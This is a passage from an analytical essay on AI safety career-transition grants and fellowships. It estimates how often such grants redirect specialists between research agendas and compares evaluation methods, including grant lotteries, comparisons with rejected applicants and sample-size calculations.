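Smith may not have started as a specialist, and might better be described as someone looking for an agenda. Still, his case shows that one-line summaries can miss a change of direction, because a grantee can change plans after the funder writes the summary. The tally above therefore undercounts redirection by an unknown amount. Smith's case also suggests that renewable stipends may do more for people changing agendas than the stipends' titles imply. Putz thought most recipients of Coefficient Giving's one-off career grants didn't reapply, so those grants offer less room for a gradual change like Turner's.

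### Four recipients chosen by their funder

Coefficient Giving profiles four people who received its career development and transition grants. All four came from outside AI safety.

| Recipient | Before the grant | What the grant paid for | Later work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexandra Souly | Software engineering at Microsoft | Summer of study and a master's in machine learning | UK AI Security Institute |
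| Bryce Cai | A start-up for computational biology tools | Three to six months of transition | SecureBio, testing AI systems for biological risks |
| Robi Rahman | Chemical engineering | Four months of part-time study and internships | Epoch AI, then technical governance at MIRI |
| Cecil Abungu | Constitutional law | A year of research in AI governance, then a PhD | AI governance research |

A funder chooses profiles like these because they went well, so the profiles can't be used to estimate the success rate. They do show that the funder is proud of bringing in capable people from other careers. Only Souly's path leads mainly to technical alignment research. Abungu's second grant helped him continue in the field he had entered with the first.

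Souly's later career comes closest to redirection. After her master's, she interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she worked on how AI systems can learn human values. She then switched to the safety of language models and helped write a widely used test of whether people can trick them into giving harmful answers. At the AI Security Institute, she first worked on safeguards and now studies whether the most advanced models show signs of misalignment. Her transition grant got her into the field, but she changed topics later, during an internship and a salaried job.

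### What happened to the grantees

The best public review of individual grants dates from 2021 and covers a time when transition grants were rare. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* examines the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every recipient had had about two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each recipient on Google and on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where people in the field publish, and compared what he found with the purpose of the grant.

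| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little found to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere judged that 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. The share is 65% without the six grants he found too little information to judge. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

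He mostly didn't contact the recipients, and he warned that finding nothing online didn't mean a person had produced nothing. When he followed up on some of these cases, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. He kept most of his verdicts private because a bad one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. The two he published in detail concern a maker of YouTube videos and a community centre in Moscow.

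Only one of the grants was for learning new skills, so the review can't show whether paying people to retrain works. But Sempere did observe that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better than the others. That favours a specialist over a newcomer if any research experience counts, but not if it has to be with the new agenda. The pilot experiment in the specimen grant would help in either case, since it lets a funder see the applicant do some of the new work first.

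By 2023 the fund had made many more grants for learning skills. A commenter on the report by Bergal and colleagues asked what share of those recipients were doing useful work in the same area several years later. A fund manager replied that nothing was public yet. Rough internal checks suggested that the grants often helped people progress faster, the manager said, but the fund had been making them in large numbers for only a few years. The managers were planning retrospective evaluations, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias, and hoped to share more within months. When the fund closed three years later, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained why but gave no figures on what had become of its grantees.

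BlueDot publishes how much it has awarded in Career Transition Grants but not what the 84 grants led to. Most recipients will have been on their grants for only a few months, so it is too early to judge the results. BlueDot has advertised that 25% of its course graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but most of those graduates never had a transition grant, and BlueDot decides which roles count.

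#### Fellowship alumni

MATS has much better data on its former fellows. Richards reports a 2024 survey answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, these groups made up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people.

The response rate implies that MATS had about 157 alumni at the time. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%, compared with 78% among respondents. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't reply. MATS also reported that three alumni had gone to work on AI capabilities, two of whom answered too late for the main statistics.

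MATS ran a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. A breakdown by cohort covers 106 of them. Adding up the cohorts gives these approximate shares:

| Reported by alumni in 2025 | Share of 106 |
| --- | --- |
| A publication since MATS | 64% |
| Funding since MATS | 46% |
| Connection with an AI safety organisation | 95% |
| Connection with a leading AI company | 81% |

The last two rows overlap, perhaps because someone on a company's safety team counts in both. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with the commentary on the same survey, which puts the share of alumni at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more in each cohort. MATS warns that the alumni who responded were probably more engaged and successful than the rest, and treats the results as an upper bound.

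In the survey, 32 respondents credited the fellowship with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A specialist may need general research skills less, but the results on contacts and references give modest support for choosing a fellowship over a stipend if she knows nobody working on the new agenda.

In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said that it had supported 446 fellows, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around a tenth had helped found an AI safety start-up. These are encouraging results for a programme that brings people into the field, but they don't measure whether specialists changed agendas. A specialist who joined MATS to leave interpretability, then went straight back to it, would still count as a success. Measuring such changes would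 require asking each fellow which agenda she worked on before the programme and which she was working on two years after it.

### Who pays when specialists do switch

Some of the clearest changes of research direction have happened inside organisations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which Smith and his colleagues had helped to develop. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, and it made further work on them a lower priority. The researchers stayed in interpretability, so the change was small, but they made it on full salary, with the same colleagues and computers, and their employer bore the cost of the work they gave up.

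An employer can also leave specialists without a post by changing direction. MIRI closed its agent-foundations team in 2024 as it turned towards policy and public communication. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about itself. Researchers who wanted to continue that work needed other funding, and a grant for this would support continuation rather than a career change. Kosoy's arrangement shows how such a grant would work. MIRI paid half her stipend and the fund paid the other half, so the fund's share could protect her research agenda if MIRI stopped paying, but it didn't particularly help her leave that agenda.

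In the period that Zhang and colleagues cover, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for funding mechanistic interpretability, which includes the work on sparse autoencoders. Its managers wanted to encourage work on other agendas because other funders and employers had become more interested in interpretability, partly due to results from the fund's own grantees. They described the change to the bar as mild to moderate.

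A higher funding bar gives an interpretability specialist a reason to leave the area but doesn't pay for the move. It may even keep her there, since the money and jobs that had made the area less neglected were still available to people who stayed. Zhang believes Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whose work on sparse autoencoders the fund had supported, and they probably continued with the same agenda in salaried jobs.

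The fund did support one inexpensive move within AI safety during the same period. Joshua Clymer, who had worked on communications and on bringing people into the field, received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical project. He and his co-authors published a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The models often didn't, even on questions they probably had the knowledge to answer. Clymer was new to technical research rather than a specialist, but $1,500 was enough for him to finish a paper. A specialist who needs to show she can work on a new agenda may not need much more money.

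### Whether entry is the right goal

The case for spending transition grants on newcomers is that the field is tiny and may be short of talent. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot put the number of people working full-time to make AI go well at "something like two to three thousand" and argued that talent is the bottleneck. While designing *The Bridge*, BlueDot also argued that the field was less short of ideas or funding than of the right people to "go all-in". If that is correct, a grant that brings a capable person into the field does more than one that moves a capable person between jobs within it.

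Newcomers may also need the money more. A programmer's employer won't pay her to learn about alignment, whereas a specialist at DeepMind can sometimes switch to it without changing jobs. Entering the field isn't easy for experienced professionals either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people who called the move the most complicated of their careers. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology.

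New researchers can also shift the field's balance, since they have no existing agenda to give up. If most of them choose AI control, it grows without anyone leaving interpretability. Funders then don't have to judge which specialists should switch areas, something they may be bad at. Habryka, for example, concluded from Turner's results that he had been at least partly wrong about one of the directions he had doubted.

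Relying on newcomers is a problem because they learn from the people already there. At least seven of the continuation grants in the tally paid people to continue work they had begun under a MATS mentor. If most of the researchers who can mentor work on an agenda that is no longer useful, many newcomers will too. Recruits can't choose the neglected agenda until someone can teach it, and a specialist who moves there early can help teach it.

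Entry grants are also cheap only at the start. The average in the tally was $23,000, against $91,000 for six months of the specialist's time, but the newcomer then needs a salary that nobody was paying before. Suppose that both take six months to retrain and are equally good afterwards, that the newcomer earns $140,000 a year, and that the specialist's existing salary continues in her new post. Over three years, the newcomer costs:

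$23,000 + 2.5 × $140,000 = $373,000

That buys two and a half years of work on the new agenda, at about $149,000 a year. The specialist also does two and a half years of new work, but the field loses three years of her old work. If a year of the old work is worth a fraction *v* of a year of the new, the cost of each extra year is:

$91,000 ÷ (2.5 − 3*v*)

If the old work is worth nothing, this comes to about $36,000. If it is worth half as much as the new work, this comes to $91,000, still well below the newcomer's cost. The two costs are equal when *v* is about 0.63, and when *v* is above 0.83, the field loses more than it gains by moving her.

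On these assumptions, redirecting a specialist is the better use of money when her present work is worth less than about three fifths of what she could do elsewhere. Newcomers usually take time to become as good as experienced researchers, which would raise that threshold. The threshold is lower if the specialist would have moved anyway, because the grant then achieves much less.

Funding entry makes more sense when a field's agendas are all about equally useful, since moving people between them gains little. After a result like DeepMind's, redirection is the better use of money if many independent researchers are still working on something that has turned out worse than they hoped. Staff at a large company can follow their team to the next problem. A transition grant would make the most difference to specialists who have no such team, because they live on individual stipends or work at small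 nonprofits that exist to pursue a single agenda.

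## Testing whether a grant changed a researcher's direction

An interpretability specialist receives a transition grant, and a year later she has a job in AI control. The job doesn't show that the grant changed her direction, because she may have been about to move anyway. A control team might already have approached her, or another funder might have paid for the transition. Her first control paper doesn't show it either, since she could have written it while living on her savings.

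Comparing a grant recipient with specialists who never applied doesn't settle whether the grant changed her direction. Applicants already want to move, so they would probably switch more often than their colleagues even if every application failed. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on economic policy, raises the same problem with a scheme that helped small firms buy creative services. The scheme may have attracted only certain types of firm, in which case a simple comparison with other firms would exaggerate its effect.

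Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the grant. For a group of specialists, it is the share who switch with a grant minus the share of the same people who would have switched without one. Nobody can observe the second share, so an evaluator has to estimate it from comparable people who did not get a grant.

### The cost of one induced redirection

Once a funder has an estimate of additionality, it can work out what it pays for each move that it causes:

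cost per induced redirection = total spent / (grants × share to specialists × difference in switching rate made by the grant)

The figures in this example are invented, except that $63,000 is BlueDot's average grant. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $63,000 and 10% of them go to specialists. Of those specialists, 70% switch agendas with a grant and 40% would have switched without one. The cost is:

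$6.3 million / (100 × 0.10 × 0.30) = $6.3 million / 3 = $2.1 million

The funder would see seven specialists switch. If it took credit for all seven, it would report a cost of $900,000 each, although four would have switched anyway.

If every grant went to a specialist, the same difference in switching rates would produce 30 induced redirections at $210,000 each.

The figure of $2.1 million per induced redirection overstates the cost of redirection in a programme that also aims to bring newcomers into the field, because it includes the cost of 90 grants to newcomers. The ten grants to specialists cost $630,000, or $210,000 for each of the three induced redirections, the same as in the all-specialist programme. The higher figure is relevant to a donor who cares only about redirection and has to fund the whole programme.

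The cost per induced redirection depends heavily on how much the grant raises the switching rate. If 60% of the specialists would have moved without a grant, each induced redirection in the all-specialist programme would cost $630,000. The cost also rises with the size of the grant. Six months of the specialist's stipend came to $91,000 in the earlier budget, so if grants raised the switching rate by 30 percentage points, each induced redirection would cost about $303,000.

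### Deciding what counts as a switch

A funder should define a switch before it sees any results, or it may choose the definition that makes its grants look most effective. One workable definition is that, two years after the funding decision, at least half of a person's research output is in an agenda that is new to her. The funder then checks again at five years. Both periods should start at the decision, since rejected applicants have no grant period.

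The second check matters because early effects don't always last. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, evaluated Creative Credits, the scheme for creative services. Participating firms were at first more likely to innovate and had faster sales growth, but 12 months after their projects ended they did not differ significantly from the control groups. By contrast, Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, report that the effects of a scheme that gave small firms vouchers to spend at research institutions appeared within two years and were still there after 12 years. Myers's NIH winners drifted back after four or five years, so they would have passed a check at two years but might have failed one at five.

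#### Reading the work or comparing the words

The most direct way to classify output is for two people who know the field to read it and assign each piece to an agenda, without knowing who received a grant. For 200 people with six pieces of work each, at ten minutes a piece, each reader would need 200 hours. A programme that spends millions of dollars can afford to pay for that. Short moves are harder to classify. If an interpretability specialist starts testing her probes as safeguards, readers may disagree about whether she has left interpretability, so they need a rule for such cases before they start.

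A computer can compare the words instead. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, did this to see whether scientists moved towards the topics of targeted calls for proposals. They gave rarer terms more weight, as in Myers's measure, then used an algorithm to reduce the vocabulary of the papers' titles and abstracts to 200 topics, based on which words tend to occur together. They scored how close each paper was to the text of the call and averaged each scientist's scores over three years.

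To adapt this to alignment, an evaluator could compare a specialist's output with a set of typical interpretability papers and a set of typical control papers. This would show how far she had moved, whereas the readers only answer yes or no. But software can misread words that have several meanings. When Myers ran the US National Library of Medicine's automatic indexer on the abstract of his own economics paper, it chose "Elasticity", which in that index means the physical property. "Control" would be a bigger problem, because papers in every agenda have control groups. A sensible compromise is to score everything by computer and have people read the borderline cases and a random sample of the rest.

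Neither method works on output that nobody can find. A control researcher at an AI company may write mostly internal reports, and an independent one may post her results in a group chat. Both would look as if they had stopped working. Myers notes that studies based on publications can detect only the redirections that succeeded, because they miss scientists who try a new topic and publish nothing. Unpublished work from before the decision is also misleading. If a specialist had a control paper half written when she applied, its publication will look like an effect of the grant.

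The gaps in the data will differ between grantees and rejected applicants, because only grantees have to report to their funder. BlueDot may ask its grantees for a brief follow-up after the grant ends. For a fair comparison, it would have to send the same questions to the people it turned down, and probably pay them to answer. It would be useful to ask how each person divided their working time between agendas over the past six months, because the answer would cover work they can't show to anyone.

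### Following applicants who narrowly missed

Rejected applicants also wanted to change direction, so they are a better comparison for grant recipients than specialists who never applied. Mancuso and Broström used records from 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. The foundation received 1,234 applications and funded 152. The researchers first compared applicants with similar scientists who could have applied but didn't, then compared funded applicants with rejected ones.

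In the five years after a funding call, applicants' papers moved towards its topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than those of scientists who hadn't applied. Rejected applicants moved by almost exactly the same amount, with no statistically significant difference from the winners. If the foundation had compared winners only with scientists who never applied, it would have attributed the shift to its grants, even though rejected applicants shifted too.

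Mancuso and Broström think that preparing an application gave people ideas and contacts, and that those who lost found money elsewhere. Social Science Space's *Simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (2018) describes a similar finding from a Swiss study, in which applicants published more whether or not they won. The Swedish applicants may also have already begun to change direction. Mancuso and Broström expect this effect to be limited, because the calls specified the topic, but they can't exclude it. If writing an application changes people's plans, an open call for specialists could redirect some of the applicants it rejects. Comparing winners with losers can't show that benefit, because both groups applied.

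The Swedish result conflicts with Myers's, since his NIH winners moved closer to a call's topic than the losers did. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the NIH setting, the field or his way of measuring similarity might explain the difference. Their result may not apply to transition grants, because most of the Swedish applicants presumably had a salary and could pursue the topic without winning. A specialist who can't afford six months without pay is more likely to need the money.

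Funders try to choose the people most likely to succeed, which can bias a comparison between grantees and rejected applicants. If a funder prefers applicants who are already changing direction, its grantees would have switched more often than the rejected applicants even without the grant. The comparison is therefore most credible near the funding cutoff, where luck plays a large part in who gets funded. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study in which 59% of the funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if different reviewers had assessed them.

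Selection also reflects judgement, not just luck. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected by a machine learning conference and found that those with higher average scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. A funder that compares its grantees with everyone it turned down will therefore mistake some of its own good judgement for an effect of the grants.

A transition funder also has to trace applicants who have lost touch. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* compares researchers who narrowly missed a first grant with those who narrowly won one. Among those who applied again later, the near misses had the higher citation impact. RoRI, an institute that studies how research works, thinks this is because unfunded researchers were more likely to reapply if their work had gone well, so the ones who struggled dropped out of the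 comparison. It doesn't conclude that rejection helped them. A transition funder would introduce the same bias if it followed only the rejected specialists who stayed in touch.

These tests require the funder to have scored its applications and kept the scores. The applicants the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold in 2023 would have made a good comparison group if the fund had tracked the ones it never paid.

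### Drawing lots

A lottery among applicants of similar merit keeps the evaluators' judgement from affecting who wins, so apart from the grant, winners and losers should differ only by chance.

A lottery can directly measure whether funding changed what recipients did, as the Dutch voucher scheme shows. In 2004, 1,044 firms applied for 100 vouchers worth €7,500 each, and the government drew lots. Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006), in *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?*, compared how many research projects winners and losers had commissioned. Out of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that wouldn't otherwise have gone ahead, one paid for a project that would have, and one went unused. They found some evidence that firms had simply started a few of the eight earlier than planned. They also warned that they had counted the extra projects without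 assessing their value. Counting researchers who changed direction has the same limit, since a grant can cause a specialist to move to an agenda that turns out to be no better.

#### What the Volkswagen Foundation learned

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used a partial lottery in a scheme for risky ideas. For the first draw, in autumn 2017, it received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into a lottery drum.

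DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports the foundation's conclusion that projects chosen by jury and by lottery had very similar results, including publications, patents and effects on careers. The lottery brought in more early-career researchers, women and researchers from small fields. Some jury members had reservations at first, but all came to favour the process, and the foundation reported no complaints from applicants.

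This result is reassuring for a funder who worries that a lottery will fill a programme with weak projects. But both groups in the comparison received money, so it tests only whether the jury chose better than chance. To learn whether the grants changed anything, a funder also has to follow the people who lost the draw.

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the Health Research Council of New Zealand's grant lottery to compare winners with losers, following 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the plausible effect of the grants ranged from a 33% reduction to a 39% increase. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, told HERC, his health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

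Since 2022, the British Academy has used a much larger lottery to award grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. In one 2023/24 round, 591 of 946 applications deserved funding and 308 received it, according to Seymour, Ranoszek and Thoung's *Small Research Grants Technical Report*. The 283 applicants with fundable proposals who missed out form a comparison group larger than any alignment funder could assemble. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), three years were too few to judge the research because a grant can last two years. The academy extended the trial to 2028.

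#### Objections to a lottery

Many funders choose at random from all proposals above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a weaker proposal can then win while a clearly stronger one loses. A funder can largely avoid this by approving the best applications, rejecting the worst and drawing lots only among those it can't rank. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers then shows the grant's effect only on that middle group. If the best applicants would have changed direction without a grant, this comparison will overstate the programme's overall effect.

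A narrow band also yields few people to study. EMBO, a European organisation of life scientists, reports that a Swiss pilot used a lottery for only about 4% of applications. At that rate, a funder would need 4,650 applications to enter 186 people in a lottery.

Specialists who lose the draw may get similar funding elsewhere. In the invented example, suppose half the specialists who lose BlueDot's draw receive a similar grant from Coefficient Giving and switch at the 70% rate. The losers' overall rate rises from 40% to 55%, and the measured difference falls from 30 points to 15. The 15-point difference correctly measures the effect of BlueDot's decision, since Coefficient Giving would have paid for some of the same moves, but it understates the effect of a grant on someone with no other offer. The evaluator needs to record the losers' other funding to distinguish these two effects.

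### Asking recipients what they would have done

Asking researchers what they would have done without the grant is much cheaper than following hundreds of people for five years, and a small programme may have little choice. BlueDot already asks this in its application process, but applicants know which answer helps them. After the grant, gratitude or the hope of another grant may influence recipients' answers, or they may misremember how likely they were to change direction without it.

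The British Academy's evaluations show how uncertain a funder remains even with such answers. In a 2022 survey, 53.2% of recipients felt that their award had helped them win further money from other sources. To estimate the scheme's value, Seymour and colleagues needed to know how much of that money recipients would not have won without the award. They had no measurement of this, so they assumed half and tested values from 30% to 60%.

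A funder could get better answers by asking applicants before it announces its decisions and having an outside evaluator withhold the replies from the people who choose the grantees. Each applicant would estimate her chance of switching agendas within two years if she doesn't get the grant. The funder can then compare the rejected applicants' forecasts with what they did. If their forecasts averaged 20% and 40% of them switched, grantees with similar forecasts probably also underestimated their chances of switching without the grant.

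### How many specialists a test needs

Even a perfectly run lottery can't say much about a handful of people. Suppose a grant raises the share of specialists who switch from 30% to 50%. A funder wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and accepts a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. The number of people it needs in each group is:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

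Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.50 and *p̄*, their average, is 0.40. The answer is about 93 people with grants and 93 without.

BlueDot lists 84 grants, so even if every one had gone to a specialist, it would not have the 93 specialists needed in each group. If only 10% of its grants go to specialists, it would have to make 930 grants, costing about $59 million, to reach 93. If the evaluator loses track of one person in five, each group has to start with about 117 people.

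The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting the hypothetical rise from 40% to 70% would take only 42 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356. Seven of the ten specialists in the hypothetical example switched, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 35% and 93%. Even if the funder knew that exactly 40% would have switched without grants, it couldn't rule out that the grants had made no difference. Measuring the share of time each person spends on the new agenda, rather than whether it exceeds half, would usually reduce the number needed, but ten would still be too few.

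### Pooling records across funders

No single alignment funder is likely to have enough specialists for this test soon, but funders could combine their records. RoRI has done this in science, collecting more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in four countries through a platform that lets funders share data confidentially.

It also found that researchers who won early grants were more likely to win later ones, largely because they applied more often. An evaluation that counts further grants as success, as one assessment of the K18 awards did, may therefore be measuring how persistently researchers apply.

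Pooling records across alignment funders would also show which rejected applicants had received money elsewhere, which each funder now has to ask them. The evaluator should compare funded and rejected applicants within each programme before combining the results. Otherwise, a programme that attracts determined people and funds most of them would make grants in general look effective.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in RoRI's study. In a field of a few thousand people, a record that someone left one small agenda for another in a given year may identify her even without her name. An independent evaluator would have to hold the records and publish only totals.

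For each applicant who agrees, a funder would need to keep only a short record of her research agenda when she applied, the agenda she wanted to join, the evaluators' score, the decision, any other funding, and what she was working on two and five years later. Funders could start keeping these records with their next round of applications, but they can't reliably reconstruct the two agendas years later from a one-line grant summary.
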